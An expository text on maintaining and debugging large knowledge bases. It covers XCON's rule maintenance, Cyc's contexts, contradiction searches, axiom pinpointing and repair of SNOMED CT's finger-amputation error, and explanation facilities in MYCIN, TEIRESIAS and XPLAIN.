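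Size made each change harder. Soloway and colleagues report that XCON performed satisfactorily even as it became increasingly difficult to modify, so the problem was hard to detect from its output. Neumann gives two reasons for the difficulty, based on an analysis of how intelligible the code was. Programmers had used various tricks over the years to force rules to run in a particular order, and XCON's developers found it increasingly hard to ensure that the order was right. Some rules also served more than one situation, so a developer who wanted to change one could not be sure of its original purpose. Yen and colleagues likewise blame rules whose function nobody had specified, and say that maintaining XCON was "such a nightmare" that Digital developed a new language.

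### What RIME made explicit

The new language, RIME, recorded what readers of the old rules had to guess. According to Neumann, each rule belonged to a "problem space", which corresponded to a subtask such as assigning power supplies. A problem space could also have a standard method. One common method, in simplified form, was to propose possible actions, eliminate the unsuitable ones, carry out the rest, and then review whether the goal had been reached. RIME supplied the rules that kept these steps in sequence, so programmers no longer needed their own tricks for doing this. Templates also limited the kinds of rule they could write.

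With this structure, a maintainer can see that a rule about voltage exists to eliminate candidates while XCON assigns power supplies, which might not have been clear from the rule's conditions alone. Digital also divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialise, partly because, as Wright and colleagues note, the product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain.

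The evidence that RIME helped is limited. Soloway and colleagues assessed its potential while Digital was still writing the new version of XCON, and Neumann calls RIME a partial remedy. He thinks the deeper fault was that individual rules mixed knowledge about which configurations are valid with knowledge about the order in which to make decisions.

AT&T separated the two in PROSE, a configurator for telephone equipment that Wright and colleagues built on a description logic called C-Classic. One shelf in this equipment has seven slots that signal packs and monitoring packs share. A formula in the knowledge base limits the number of signal packs to seven minus the number of monitoring packs. The formula means the same whichever packs the engineer chooses first. PROSE used the same axioms to generate configurations and to check those that customers had drawn up. C-Classic caught many inconsistencies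 before anyone used the knowledge base.

Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's, so the comparison is reasonable. Wright and colleagues say that product experts, with a little help, easily understood the axioms and corrected misunderstandings during code inspections. This is the developers' impression, not the result of a test like those with Z or temporal logic. C-Classic is also deliberately weak, with no negation and no true "or", and programmers could write some conditions in ordinary C.

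Even clear axioms did not record every reason behind them. Most of PROSE's compatibility rules came from the physical structure of the product, but some were there for marketing, and others made manufacturing cheaper. A limit of four packs looks the same whatever the reason for it, and an engineer who redesigns the shelf has to know that reason before deleting the limit.

### Cyc and its contexts

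Cyc is much larger than XCON and has no single task. Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that his team had spent a person-century on it since 1984. They had written about a million axioms by hand, using about 100,000 concepts. One of these axioms is that you have to be awake to eat. Cyc had also inferred and stored millions more axioms.

Lenat argues that the exact number of axioms is unimportant. Cyc had about a thousand occupations and one assertion that any two of them are probably independent unless one is a kind of the other. Without that assertion, his team would have needed another million, such as "Surgeons are rarely masons". The general assertion keeps the text short, but the number of conclusions can grow much faster than the text. An editor who adds one occupation adds about a thousand default conclusions about how it relates to the others.

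Lenat's team first tried to make every assertion in Cyc as independent of context as possible and put them all in one pool. But everyday truths have exceptions. For example, you can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, except during heart surgery or in the dark. The team therefore changed the language so that each assertion belongs to one or more explicit contexts, called microtheories, and each context lists its assumptions.

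Suppose an everyday context assumes L, "there is enough light", and contains N, "you can see people's noses". Another context describes total darkness and contains "you cannot see anything". Copying N into the second context would create a contradiction. Cyc requires the copy to include the missing assumption, so N becomes L → N. L is false in the dark, so L → N is true whether or not anyone can see a nose, and there is no contradiction.

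The employer could use contexts in the same way for successive editions of the staff handbook. If the 2025 edition requires 12 months' service and the 2026 edition requires six, an employee with eight months is eligible only in the 2026 context. A manager who asks about eligibility has to choose the right context, and one who chooses the wrong one will get a valid derivation from last year's rules.

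Size also changed how Cyc deals with uncertainty. Its assertions originally had numerical certainty factors, like the rules of the medical expert system MYCIN. Lenat explains that people who write such numbers start adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place so that one rule slightly overrides another. Each new number is also ranked against all the old ones, even those its author didn't think about. This became unmanageable with dozens of people choosing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now treats most assertions as true by default, uses explicit statements that one assertion is more likely than another, and compares arguments for and against a conclusion.

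Cyc is non-monotonic because a new argument can outweigh an old one. Lenat's team also gave up completeness in exchange for speed and a more expressive language. So Cyc may fail to find an argument for or against a conclusion even when there is one in the knowledge base.

In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that systems like Cyc can be trustworthy even when their arguments are long, because people can read the full line of reasoning and audit where each piece of knowledge came from. This is an advantage over a neural network for someone who doubts a particular answer. But the audit covers only an answer that Cyc has already given, so it doesn't show which other answers would be wrong. With default rules, the auditor also needs to know that the search for counterarguments was thorough.

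Most outsiders cannot do the audit anyway. Chaudhri and colleagues complain that Cyc's intellectual property is restricted and that OpenCyc, the open version, contains only a small fraction of it. They think it is still unclear how far users can get without Cyc's everyday knowledge. But performance has since improved a great deal on many of the tasks Lenat hoped Cyc would help with, such as translation, grammar correction and speech understanding, largely through neural networks and through knowledge graphs, which mostly leave out everyday knowledge.

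AI safety researchers have also discussed using Cyc as a dictionary for interpreting neural networks. An English word can have dozens of meanings, and Cyc has a separate term for each. If researchers linked parts of a network to these terms, they could test the links by checking whether the network treats Cyc's assertions as true. The size of the collection would help, because with so many assertions to test, a wrong link should fail on some of them.

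Sceptics doubt that Cyc would be worth the price. Language models can already generate large collections of everyday knowledge, and a buyer could estimate the value of the full Cyc collection by training a model on the free parts. The counterargument that generated collections lack unambiguous, human-readable labels is probably weaker now that language models have improved. Even a link that passed every test would not be certain, because axioms never rule out every unintended interpretation.

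### Searching for contradictions

A program can look for contradictions that no reader would find, but no program can determine, for every set of first-order axioms, whether the set is consistent. If a contradiction exists, a complete prover will eventually find it, but this may take longer than anyone can wait. On a large file, the prover tends to derive so many irrelevant consequences that it makes little progress.

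Stephan Schulz, Geoff Sutcliffe, Josef Urban and Adam Pease published a way around this in 2017. Their tool picks predicates or other symbols, selects a subset of axioms centred on them, and gives only that subset to a theorem prover. This is valid because entailment is monotonic, so if a few dozen axioms entail a contradiction, every knowledge base that contains them does too. They tried the tool on several large collections and found inconsistencies. They then extracted the axioms that produced each contradiction and analysed them, partly by hand, to find the ones that were probably wrong.

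In the leave file, a search that started from HasDesk would pick up the rule about permanent posts, then the rule about eligibility, then Rule 1, and could reach all eight axioms about Eve after a few rounds. A search that stopped one round too early would report no contradiction, so failing to find one is weak evidence that the knowledge base is consistent.

Simpler languages allow more systematic searches for errors. Wikidata, the public collection of facts that volunteers edit, has a vast number of items but arranges them into classes fairly simply. Ege Atacan Doğan and Peter Patel-Schneider looked for violations of disjointness, where an item or a class falls under two classes that are supposed to share no members. They wrote database queries to find the violations and to separate the "culprits" that caused them from the items and classes that only inherited the problem.

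A mistake high in a hierarchy spreads to everything below it. Suppose events and organisations are declared disjoint, and an editor makes "festival" a subclass of both. If Wikidata had 50 kinds of festival and 10,000 individual ones, that edit would produce 10,051 violations, including the one for "festival" itself. Removing one subclass link would clear them all, but a volunteer who started with a list of individual festivals could spend months correcting entries that were fine. The number of violations is therefore a poor guide to the number of mistakes. It also depends on how many classes have been declared disjoint, so a part of Wikidata with no violations may simply have no such declarations.

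Wikidata stays usable despite its contradictions because people mostly query it as a database. A classical reasoner that took all of Wikidata's statements as axioms could derive any statement from a single contradiction.

### What modules let a reader ignore

Splitting a large knowledge base into modules reduces how much a maintainer has to read, if few conclusions depend on axioms from several modules. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) is about a system that turned astronomers' descriptions of observations into the details needed to schedule the telescope. The paper proposes dividing the system's rules into groups so that a maintainer needs to know as little as possible before changing a rule, and uses the same method to measure how strongly the rules depend on each other.

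Logicians have an exact standard for a safe division. Take the predicates that a module uses. The rest of the knowledge base is harmless to the module if adding it yields no new conclusions that use only those predicates. The larger knowledge base is then a conservative extension of the module, and someone who wants to know what follows about those predicates can ignore everything else. (Programs that look for the causes of a conclusion use related methods to discard irrelevant axioms.)

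The leave file fails this standard if it is split into a personnel module, containing Rule 1 and the rule about permanent posts, and a facilities module, containing the rule about desks and ¬HasDesk(eve). Together the modules entail ¬Eligible(eve), but the personnel module alone does not, even though Eligible is a personnel predicate. The inference depends on PermanentPost, the only predicate the two modules share. A maintainer can see from a list of shared predicates where one module might affect another, but has to run the reasoner on both to learn whether it does.

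Shared names also cause trouble when modules use them differently. Chaudhri and colleagues want engineers to be able to install knowledge modules as easily as software libraries, but they give an example of why this is hard: "the bottle contains wine" and "the wine contains alcohol" use "contains" in different senses. Suppose a warehouse module has a rule that whatever contains something is a container, and a chemistry module has the fact Contains(wine, alcohol). Each is sensible alone, but together they imply that wine is a container.

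Cyc's contexts offer more protection because an assertion made in one context does not apply in another unless someone imports it with its assumptions. This works only if the author has listed those assumptions, and people tend to leave out whatever they take for granted. Contexts also separate statements that should be checked against each other. If personnel and facilities each had their own context, Eve's missing desk would cause no contradiction, and personnel could go on listing her as having a desk. The fire officer's list would then be right or wrong depending on which context it came from.

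## Tracing an unwanted conclusion to the axioms behind it

SNOMED CT once entailed that every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand. A search for contradictions could not have found this error, because SNOMED CT's editors used a version of EL, a small description logic without negation, and every EL ontology is consistent, as Peñaloza points out in *Explaining Axiom Pinpointing*. Someone had to look at the conclusion and know that it was wrong. In Peñaloza's example, if nobody notices such an error, an insurer might pay a patient who lost a finger the larger sum due for an arm.

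An editor who notices the error still has to find its cause. Six of the nearly 380,000 axioms were responsible, and Peñaloza thinks finding them without a program would have been almost impossible.

### Three classes for each body part

EL lets an editor write "and" and "there is", but it has no way to state that a relation is transitive. If the finger is part of the hand and the hand is part of the upper limb, an EL reasoner does not conclude that the finger is part of the upper limb. Subsumption, however, is transitive in every description logic, so SNOMED CT used subclasses to represent parts. Suntisrivaraporn, Baader and colleagues, in *Replacing SEP-Triplets in SNOMED CT using Tractable Description Logic Operators*, describe the encoding, which gives each body part three classes. For the hand, they are:

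- the entity class, whose members are whole hands
- the part class, whose members are proper parts of hands, such as fingers
- the structure class, which contains the members of both

An editor records that fingers are parts of hands by making the finger's structure class a subclass of the hand's part class. The reasoner follows the subclass links from whole fingers to finger structures, and in turn to hand parts, hand structures and upper-limb parts. Another axiom makes every upper-limb part a part of some upper limb, so every whole finger is part of an upper limb.

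Seyed, Rector and colleagues note in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT* that a disease of a part usually counts as a disease of the whole. Myocarditis (inflammation of the heart's muscular wall) is a kind of carditis (inflammation of the heart), but not a kind of pancarditis (inflammation throughout the heart). The SNOMED CT encoding expresses this difference by locating carditis in the heart's structure class and pancarditis in its entity class. Ordinary medical language mostly leaves doctors to infer the distinction. For example, they understand that an operation on a finger is an operation on the hand, but that amputating a finger is not amputating the hand.

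### From a finger to a hand

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn, in *Debugging SNOMED CT Using Axiom Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL+*, reproduce the error in a simplified ontology of twelve axioms, α1 to α12. Only four of them matter here. In the notation of the parental-leave rules, with ↔ for "if and only if", they are:

α1: ∀x(AmpOfFinger(x) ↔ Amputation(x) ∧ ∃y(Site(x, y) ∧ FingerStructure(y)))

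α2: ∀x(AmpOfHand(x) ↔ Amputation(x) ∧ ∃y(Site(x, y) ∧ HandStructure(y)))

α8: ∀x(HandPart(x) → HandStructure(x) ∧ ∃y(PartOf(x, y) ∧ HandEntity(y)))

α11: ∀x(FingerStructure(x) → HandPart(x))

The derivation is short:

1. Take any amputation of a finger. By α1, it is an amputation, and its site is in the finger's structure class.
2. By α11, that site is also in the hand's part class.
3. By α8, the site is therefore in the hand's structure class.
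4. An amputation whose site is in the hand's structure class is an amputation of a hand, by α2.

Axioms α3 and α4 define injuries to the finger and the hand in the same way, with Injury in place of Amputation. The same four steps then show that every injury to a finger is an injury to a hand, which is what a doctor would want. The two derivations differ only in their predicate names, so a reasoner that derives one conclusion will also derive the other.

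The error disappears if α1 and α2 use the entity classes FingerEntity and HandEntity. An amputation of a finger then has a whole finger as its site. The axioms still imply that this finger belongs to the hand's part class and structure class, but not that it belongs to the class of whole hands. All the axioms hold in a model with one amputated finger, one hand and one upper limb, where the operation is not an amputation of the hand.

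If only α1 were changed, the conclusion about hands would still follow, because a whole finger is also in the finger's structure class. Changing only α2 would block that conclusion but leave α1 wrong, since removing a fingertip would still count as amputating a finger.

### What a justification contains

A justification for a conclusion is a set of axioms from the knowledge base that entails the conclusion but no longer does if any one axiom is removed. In the twelve-axiom ontology, the only justification for the amputation error is {α1, α2, α8, α11}. The justification for the conclusion about injuries is {α3, α4, α8, α11}. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn call such sets MinAs, and the search for them is called axiom pinpointing. In SNOMED CT itself, the justification for the amputation error had six axioms because the real definitions of the two amputations were more complicated than α1 and α2.

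A justification lists the premises of an argument but, unlike a proof, omits the steps between them. Its content also depends on how the author divided the knowledge into axioms. Axiom α8 states both that hand parts belong to the hand's structure class and that each is part of a whole hand, but the derivation uses only the first statement. An editor who deleted α8 to remove the error would lose both statements. Peñaloza describes "laconic" justifications, which contain only the parts of axioms that the conclusion needs.

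### Finding one among 379,704 axioms

The simplest way to compute a justification is to delete axioms one at a time. The program removes an axiom, uses the reasoner to check whether the conclusion still follows, and puts the axiom back if it doesn't. On the twelve-axiom ontology, it puts back α1, α2, α8 and α11 and leaves the other eight out. Entailment is monotonic, so if the conclusion doesn't follow without α1, it still won't follow without α1 after more axioms are removed. The program therefore needs to test each axiom only once.

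Testing the axioms one at a time is slow on a large file. A faster method splits the set in half. If one half entails the conclusion, the program discards the other half and splits again. If neither does, the justification has axioms in both halves, so the program reduces the first half while keeping all of the second, then reduces the second while keeping only what remains of the first. In the twelve-axiom example, neither α1–α6 nor α7–α12 entails the conclusion alone. The program keeps α7–α12 while it reduces α1–α6 to α1 and α2, then keeps those two while it reduces α7–α12 to α8 and α11.

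For a justification of size s in an ontology of n axioms, the number of tests grows roughly as

(s − 1) + s · log(n/s)

Baader and Suntisrivaraporn estimate about a hundred tests for a nine-axiom justification in SNOMED CT, compared with several hundred thousand for the first method.

The third method first discards axioms that cannot affect the conclusion. It starts with the name AmpOfFinger and treats each definition as two implications, one in each direction. Whenever it has reached every name on the left of an implication, it adds the implication to a module and counts the names on the right as reached. From AmpOfFinger it reaches Amputation, Site and FingerStructure, then HandPart, HandStructure and AmpOfHand, and eventually the classes for the upper limb. It never reaches Injury or the finger's part and entity classes, so the module leaves out α3, α4, α5 and α6.

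An axiom with an unreached name on its left can safely be left out because, in this logic, it becomes trivially true if nothing falls under that name. Baader and Suntisrivaraporn prove that the module contains every justification for placing the starting class under any other class. The program can then run either of the other methods on the module instead of the whole ontology.

They tried all three on the amputation error in the January 2005 release of SNOMED CT, which had 379,704 axioms, using an ordinary PC of the time.

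| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete one axiom at a time | No answer after 24 hours |
| Split the set in half | Six-axiom justification after 26 minutes |
| Extract a module, then split it in half | 57-axiom module in 0.04 seconds, then a justification in about half a second |

The program also confirmed that this justification was the only one. It removed each of the justification's axioms from the module in turn, and each time the conclusion no longer followed from the rest.

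One error is a small test, so they also ran the third method on 27,477 subsumptions, about 0.5% of those that SNOMED CT entailed. Finding a justification took about a second on average. Justifications had seven axioms on average, and the largest had 36. 68% of the subsumptions had only one justification. Modules were so small (53 axioms on average) that deleting one axiom at a time was slightly faster than splitting in half.

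Most of these sampled conclusions were presumably correct, so the figures describe SNOMED CT's conclusions in general rather than its errors. They still suggest that an editor who doubts a conclusion can usually get a short list of the axioms behind it quickly.

Another approach is to change the reasoner so that it records which axioms it uses. This needs no extra tests, but the recorded set may contain axioms that the conclusion doesn't need. An early version ran out of memory and crashed after a few hours on SNOMED CT. Peñaloza reports that later work made the approach practical when combined with a step that deletes the unneeded axioms, usually only one or two.

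### How many justifications there can be

Finding one justification in EL takes fairly little computation, but finding all of them may be impossible in practice because there can be so many. Suppose ten links lead from one class to another, and either of two axioms can supply each link. For example, "finger structures are hand parts" and "finger structures are hand parts that contain bone" both supply the link from finger to hand. A justification needs one axiom per link, so these 20 axioms yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. With 30 links and 60 axioms, there are over a billion.

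Finding the smallest justification is also hard for a program. A justification is minimal in that no axiom in it is superfluous, but another justification may be much smaller. If an editor had also entered "every amputation of a finger is an amputation of a hand" directly, that axiom would be a justification by itself. The deletion method might remove it first and return α1, α2, α8 and α11 instead. Deciding whether a justification of at most k axioms exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

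SNOMED CT is far from these worst cases. Peñaloza cites a finding that, on average, fewer than 40 of its axioms appear in at least one justification for a given conclusion. A knowledge base with many redundant axioms, perhaps because several teams entered the same facts in different words, could be much worse.

### Repairs, and why logic cannot choose between them

To remove a conclusion by deleting axioms, an editor has to delete at least one axiom from every justification for it, because any justification left intact still entails the conclusion. The set of deleted axioms is called a hitting set, and it is a minimal repair if no axiom can be left out of it. Raymond Reiter developed this method in a 1987 theory of diagnosis, and engineers also use it to locate faults in electronic circuits.

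Suppose a conclusion has the justifications {a, b} and {b, c}. The program finds {a, b} first and tries removing each of its axioms:

- Without b, the conclusion no longer follows, so {b} is a repair.
- Without a, the conclusion still follows from {b, c}. The program has to remove b or c as well, which gives {a, b} and {a, c}.

Deleting b alone removes the conclusion, so {a, b} is not a minimal repair. The minimal repairs are {b} and {a, c}. The same search finds all the justifications, because each time the conclusion still follows after a deletion, the program looks for another justification.

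Here is an invented case with this pattern, in which the unwanted conclusion is again that amputating a finger is amputating the hand:

a. Every amputation of a finger is an operation on the hand.

b. Every operation on the hand is an amputation of the hand.

c. Every amputation of a finger is an operation on the hand that requires an anaesthetic.

Axiom b is clearly the mistake. Suppose we replace "amputation of a finger" with "amputation of a toe" and "amputation of the hand" with "operation on the upper limb". Axiom b becomes "every operation on the hand is an operation on the upper limb", which is true. The mistakes are now a and c, which make a toe operation an operation on the hand. Both versions have the same logical pattern, so a program that considered only the pattern would have to recommend the same repair for both and would be wrong in one of them. Preferring the smaller repair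 doesn't solve this, since it gives {b} each time.

In the simplified ontology, the amputation error has four minimal repairs, each of which deletes one axiom (α1, α2, α8 or α11). None is satisfactory. Without α8 or α11, an injured finger no longer counts as an injured hand. Without α1, the reasoner can't even infer that an amputation of a finger is an amputation, and without α2, it can't recognise an amputation of a hand from its site. The right correction is to rewrite α1 and α2. The method can't suggest this because it only deletes axioms, but the editor can still use its list of repairs to see which axioms to examine.

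An editor may need a medical expert to decide how to fix an error, and users have to work with the faulty version in the meantime. When Peñaloza wrote, SNOMED CT came out twice a year. Researchers have proposed ways to reason around a known error. The cautious method accepts a conclusion only if it would hold after every minimal repair. In the simplified ontology, this loses the correct conclusion about injured fingers, because two of the four repairs remove it. The brave method accepts any conclusion that would hold after at least one repair. It keeps the conclusion about injured fingers, but its answers may depend on repairs that no editor would make together.

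### Root errors and derived errors

Justifications can also help an editor tell a root error from the errors that follow from it, as with the festivals in the Wikidata example. Seyed and colleagues noticed that SNOMED CT had no axioms preventing something from being both a whole heart and a proper part of one, although the encoding assumes that nothing can be both. Suppose an editor working in a description logic with negation tries to add the missing axiom for the hand but picks the wrong class, and makes the hand's part class disjoint from its structure class.

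Every hand part is in the structure class by α8, so the part class can no longer have any members. Finger structures are hand parts by α11, so there can be no finger structures either. It then follows from α1 and α3 that nobody can have a finger amputated or injured. The editor now sees at least four impossible classes, and a full anatomy could have hundreds.

Only the hand's part class is a root error here. Its justification consists of the new axiom and α8. The justification for the finger's structure class contains both of these and α11, and the one for amputations of the finger adds α1. An editor who compares these sets can see that the later errors depend on the first and that α11 and α1 are probably not the cause. Deleting α11 would make finger structures possible again, but the hand would still have no parts.

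This comparison works when one justification lies inside another. It would miss the connection between the amputation error and a similar one about toes and feet, because the toe and foot definitions would have their own axioms. The two justifications might then have nothing in common, even though the editors made the same mistake in both. According to Peñaloza, the analysis of the amputation error revealed a systematic fault in how SNOMED CT's editors modelled body parts. People had to recognise this fault from the six axioms that a program had found.

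### Letting a program ask the questions

In interactive debugging, an editor chooses among repairs by answering questions about the subject matter instead of the axioms' history. The editor starts by stating what is wrong, in this case that the knowledge base must not entail that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. The program computes the minimal repairs, known as diagnoses. It then shows the editor a statement that would rule out some of them, and the editor decides whether the intended knowledge base should entail it. The answer becomes a new requirement, and the program repeats the process until one repair is left.

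For the four axioms, a good first question is whether everything in the finger's structure class should also be in the hand's structure class. It should. Deleting α8 or α11 then no longer removes the unwanted conclusion, because the required statement links the finger to the hand without them. That leaves α1 and α2 as candidates for deletion. The program could next ask whether every amputation of a finger is an amputation at a site in the finger's structure class. This is also true, since whole fingers belong to that class, so only α2 remains.

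Two correct answers have located a faulty axiom. They have not revealed that α1 is also faulty, because the one conclusion the editor complained about can be explained without that fault. Someone would have to notice separately that the axioms count losing a fingertip as losing a finger.

An editor could easily get the first question wrong, though. "Finger structure" sounds like a technical name for a finger, and no finger is a hand. If the editor answers no for that reason, the program rules out the two faulty axioms and identifies α8 or α11 as the fault, although both are correct. Interactive debugging is guaranteed to find the true fault only if every answer is right.

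Patrick Rodler and colleagues tested how computer science students on a master's course in knowledge engineering trace errors to the axioms behind them in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?*. Each student received a written description of a university or an IT department, and an ontology of the same subject that contained planted errors. The students had to find the faulty axioms with a debugging tool.

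In the first study, 29 students had to think of their own test cases, statements that the intended ontology should or should not entail. They found 77% of the faulty axioms on average, but only 10 students found all five. The correct repair was always among the top three on the screen for 14 of the students, but this made no difference. Five of them found all five faulty axioms, as did 5 of the other 15. Many students who could see the correct repair kept adding test cases, which suggests that a good ranking of repairs doesn't much help someone who can't recognise the correct one.

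The second study compared the two approaches directly. Each of 23 students debugged one ontology with their own test cases and the other by answering the program's questions. Each ontology initially had over 1,000 possible repairs.

| | Answering questions | Writing test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty axioms found | 91% | 89% |
| Students who found all of them | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |
| Average time | 25 minutes | 34 minutes |
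| Average mouse clicks | 64 | 139 |

Answering questions took students less time and effort than writing test cases, but it did not make them significantly more accurate. They needed about 90 seconds to answer a question and 140 to write a test case. They also needed slightly fewer questions than test cases, because the program was better at choosing informative statements. Neither study included students working without a debugger, so the results don't show how much either version helped compared with reading the axioms.

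About a quarter of the students in the second study made at least one mistake in their answers or test cases, even though they had better training than the first group and the description contained the information they needed. Yet their average confidence that they had finished without a mistake was over 90% with both approaches. In the first study, students were 83% confident on average, but only 34% succeeded. Those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded, so an editor's confidence is a poor reason to trust a repair.

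In the first study, 24% of the statements that students listed in their test cases as ones that should not follow were wrong, compared with 10% of those that should. In the pen-and-paper tests, negation and nested expressions caused the most trouble. Rodler and colleagues built a simple scoring model from these results, and its scores helped to predict which statements another group of students would misjudge. They suggest that a debugger should prefer questions that people can answer reliably, and questions whose answer is likely to be yes. Asking slightly more questions may well be safer if they are easier to answer.

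The ontologies in these tests had roughly 50 or 60 classes. SNOMED CT is thousands of times larger, and nobody has a written description of medicine that answers every question about it. But SNOMED CT's editors have far more practice than the students had, and the program's questions would concern only the axioms in a few justifications.

### How SNOMED CT represents anatomy now

Correcting α1 and α2 removes one error, but the encoding makes the same kind of error easy to repeat. Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues found that many of SNOMED CT's groups of three classes were incomplete, and that editors often used a structure class as if it meant the body part itself. A subclass link could also mean either that one class is a kind of another or that it is part of another.

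The proposed solution was to state the facts about parts directly, in a slightly richer logic that has rules for combining relations. One rule makes "proper part of" transitive. Under another, which is used for injuries, whatever is located in a part is also located in the whole. Amputations use a separate relation, "has exact location", that does not carry over from part to whole. An editor still has to choose correctly, but the choice is now between two relations with different names, and each body part needs only one class.

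The change reduced the number of classes in the anatomical part of SNOMED CT from 54,380 to 18,125, and the time to compute the class hierarchy from 900 seconds to 19. The researchers first had to find and complete the unfinished groups, which took considerable effort.

Other parts of SNOMED CT still referred to the old structure and part classes. In *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, Baader, Schulz and colleagues tried to define these classes in the new terms. They defined a hand structure, for example, as anything that is part of a hand, including the whole hand. One of the old links, from finger structures to hand parts, no longer followed from these definitions. An extra rule would restore it but create a circular dependency between "part of" and "proper part of" that OWL 2 does not allow. The team's own reasoner could handle the rule, but standard OWL reasoners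 would reject a file containing it.

Peñaloza reports that SNOMED CT no longer contains the amputation error. SNOMED International's current *SNOMED CT OWL Reference Set Specification* includes the kind of axioms the researchers wanted. It defines "Proper part of" as transitive and as a special case of "All or part of". It also includes rules that combine relations. For example, a medicine that contains amoxicillin sodium also contains amoxicillin, because amoxicillin sodium is a modification of amoxicillin.

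Structure classes are also still in use. The specification defines kidney disease as a disease whose site is in "Kidney structure", so a disease of any part of the kidney qualifies. An editor defining a new procedure therefore still has to know whether "structure" includes the parts.

Someone who wants to trace a conclusion in the current version also needs the axiom file, which SNOMED International publishes separately from a simpler table of relationships computed from the axioms. The table suits ordinary databases, but it leaves out the axioms that make relations transitive. A hospital that loads only the table can see that one class is a subclass of another, but it may lack the axioms needed to find out why.

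## Explaining a derivation and checking that it is sound

A justification lists the axioms that lead to a conclusion, but an editor still has to work out how they combine. Some expert systems of the 1970s could already display the steps. The best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It prompted the user for details about a patient and applied several hundred rules.

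### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN worked backward from its goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one, and the conditions of those rules became new goals. When it had no rule for a goal, it prompted the doctor for the information.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977) reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays a message that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 37 in English. MYCIN has already established three of the rule's conditions, which concern the organism's shape, its reaction to a stain and whether it needs oxygen. Under the rule, if these conditions hold and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) that the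 organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria.

If the doctor asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves up one goal. It explains that it needs the category in order to identify the organism, and prints the rule that connects them. HOW moves down, from a conclusion to its support. When the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's need for oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks about the stain, it answers "You said so," because the doctor entered that fact.

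MYCIN could explain its reasoning because it stored each consultation as a tree of goals. For each goal, the tree recorded the questions MYCIN had asked and the rules it had tried, including the condition that caused any rule to fail. MYCIN answered WHY by moving up the tree and HOW by moving down it. It could also use the recorded failures to explain why it had not reached a particular decision. It generated the English from templates for the roughly 60 building blocks of the rule language, so editing a rule automatically changed its explanation.

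### Tracing a wrong diagnosis with TEIRESIAS

Randall Davis wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to help experts correct MYCIN. In a session that Davis (1979) prints in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, MYCIN lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a likely cause of an infection, and the expert disagrees. They find the cause like this:

1. TEIRESIAS shows Rule 184, which suggested *Pseudomonas* partly because the organism's category was unknown. The expert accepts the rule but objects that MYCIN should have placed the organism in the Enterobacteriaceae.
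2. TEIRESIAS shows two rules that could have done so, and marks the condition on which each one failed. The expert thinks both are correct and that neither should have applied to this patient.
3. TEIRESIAS asks whether a rule is missing. The expert says yes and types one in English, with two conditions.

TEIRESIAS matched individual words rather than parsing sentences, so it misread the new rule and turned the two conditions into four, one of which was that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. It then printed its interpretation for the expert to correct. While correcting it, the expert deleted a condition, began to doubt the choice, asked for a list and saw that the wrong condition had been deleted.

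MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion even though the expert found nothing wrong with any of the rules it displayed. Rule 184 has a condition about what MYCIN has established, rather than about the patient, so a missing rule was enough to trigger it. Davis had deleted that rule for the demonstration. The session therefore shows how the method works with an expert who knows the right answer, but not how often doctors would succeed with it.

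### Reasons that the rules leave out

William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules and found that the rules lacked knowledge he had assumed they contained. One example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) is a rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to children under 8. MYCIN can print this rule but cannot give the reason for it, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, because stained teeth matter less than an infection that could kill the child.

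Some of MYCIN's strategy was also hidden in the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535 suggests two bacteria if the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17 and the patient is an alcoholic. In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. But MYCIN checked them in order and asked the doctor about anything it didn't know, so putting age before alcoholism kept it from asking whether a young child was an alcoholic. The earlier conditions made it confirm meningitis before considering the type, and the type before considering particular bacteria. This is a sensible way to diagnose, but no rule states it, so WHY could not reveal it.

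Other features of the order had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. A student watching MYCIN ask its questions therefore could not tell whether there was a medical reason for their sequence.

Adding the reasons is difficult. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they followed every day, or did so slowly and tentatively. An explanation also has no natural end, since explaining the tetracycline rule eventually leads to the chemistry of molecular bonds. He thought people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches a pattern they already know, such as a drug causing an unwanted change in the body. A demonstration program restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis in this way, relating each to a stage of infection. Its explanation for Rule 535 was that alcoholics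 can inhale secretions that carry organisms from the throat to the lungs, and that their defences are weak.

A satisfying reason does not prove that a rule is right, however. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists later discredited this explanation, but the rule was still useful. A wrong rule could presumably come with an equally memorable reason. Clancey later came to regard such explanations as rationales that people construct afterwards, which help later readers interpret and improve a rule (*Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, 1993).

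### XPLAIN

William Swartout solved this by having a program write the expert system and record its reasons as it did so. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) applies this to digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly too high a dose. An existing advisor program asked for the patient's calcium level but, when the doctor asked why, answered only that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium. It could also list its steps, but some were bookkeeping that would puzzle a doctor, such as removing a condition from a list.

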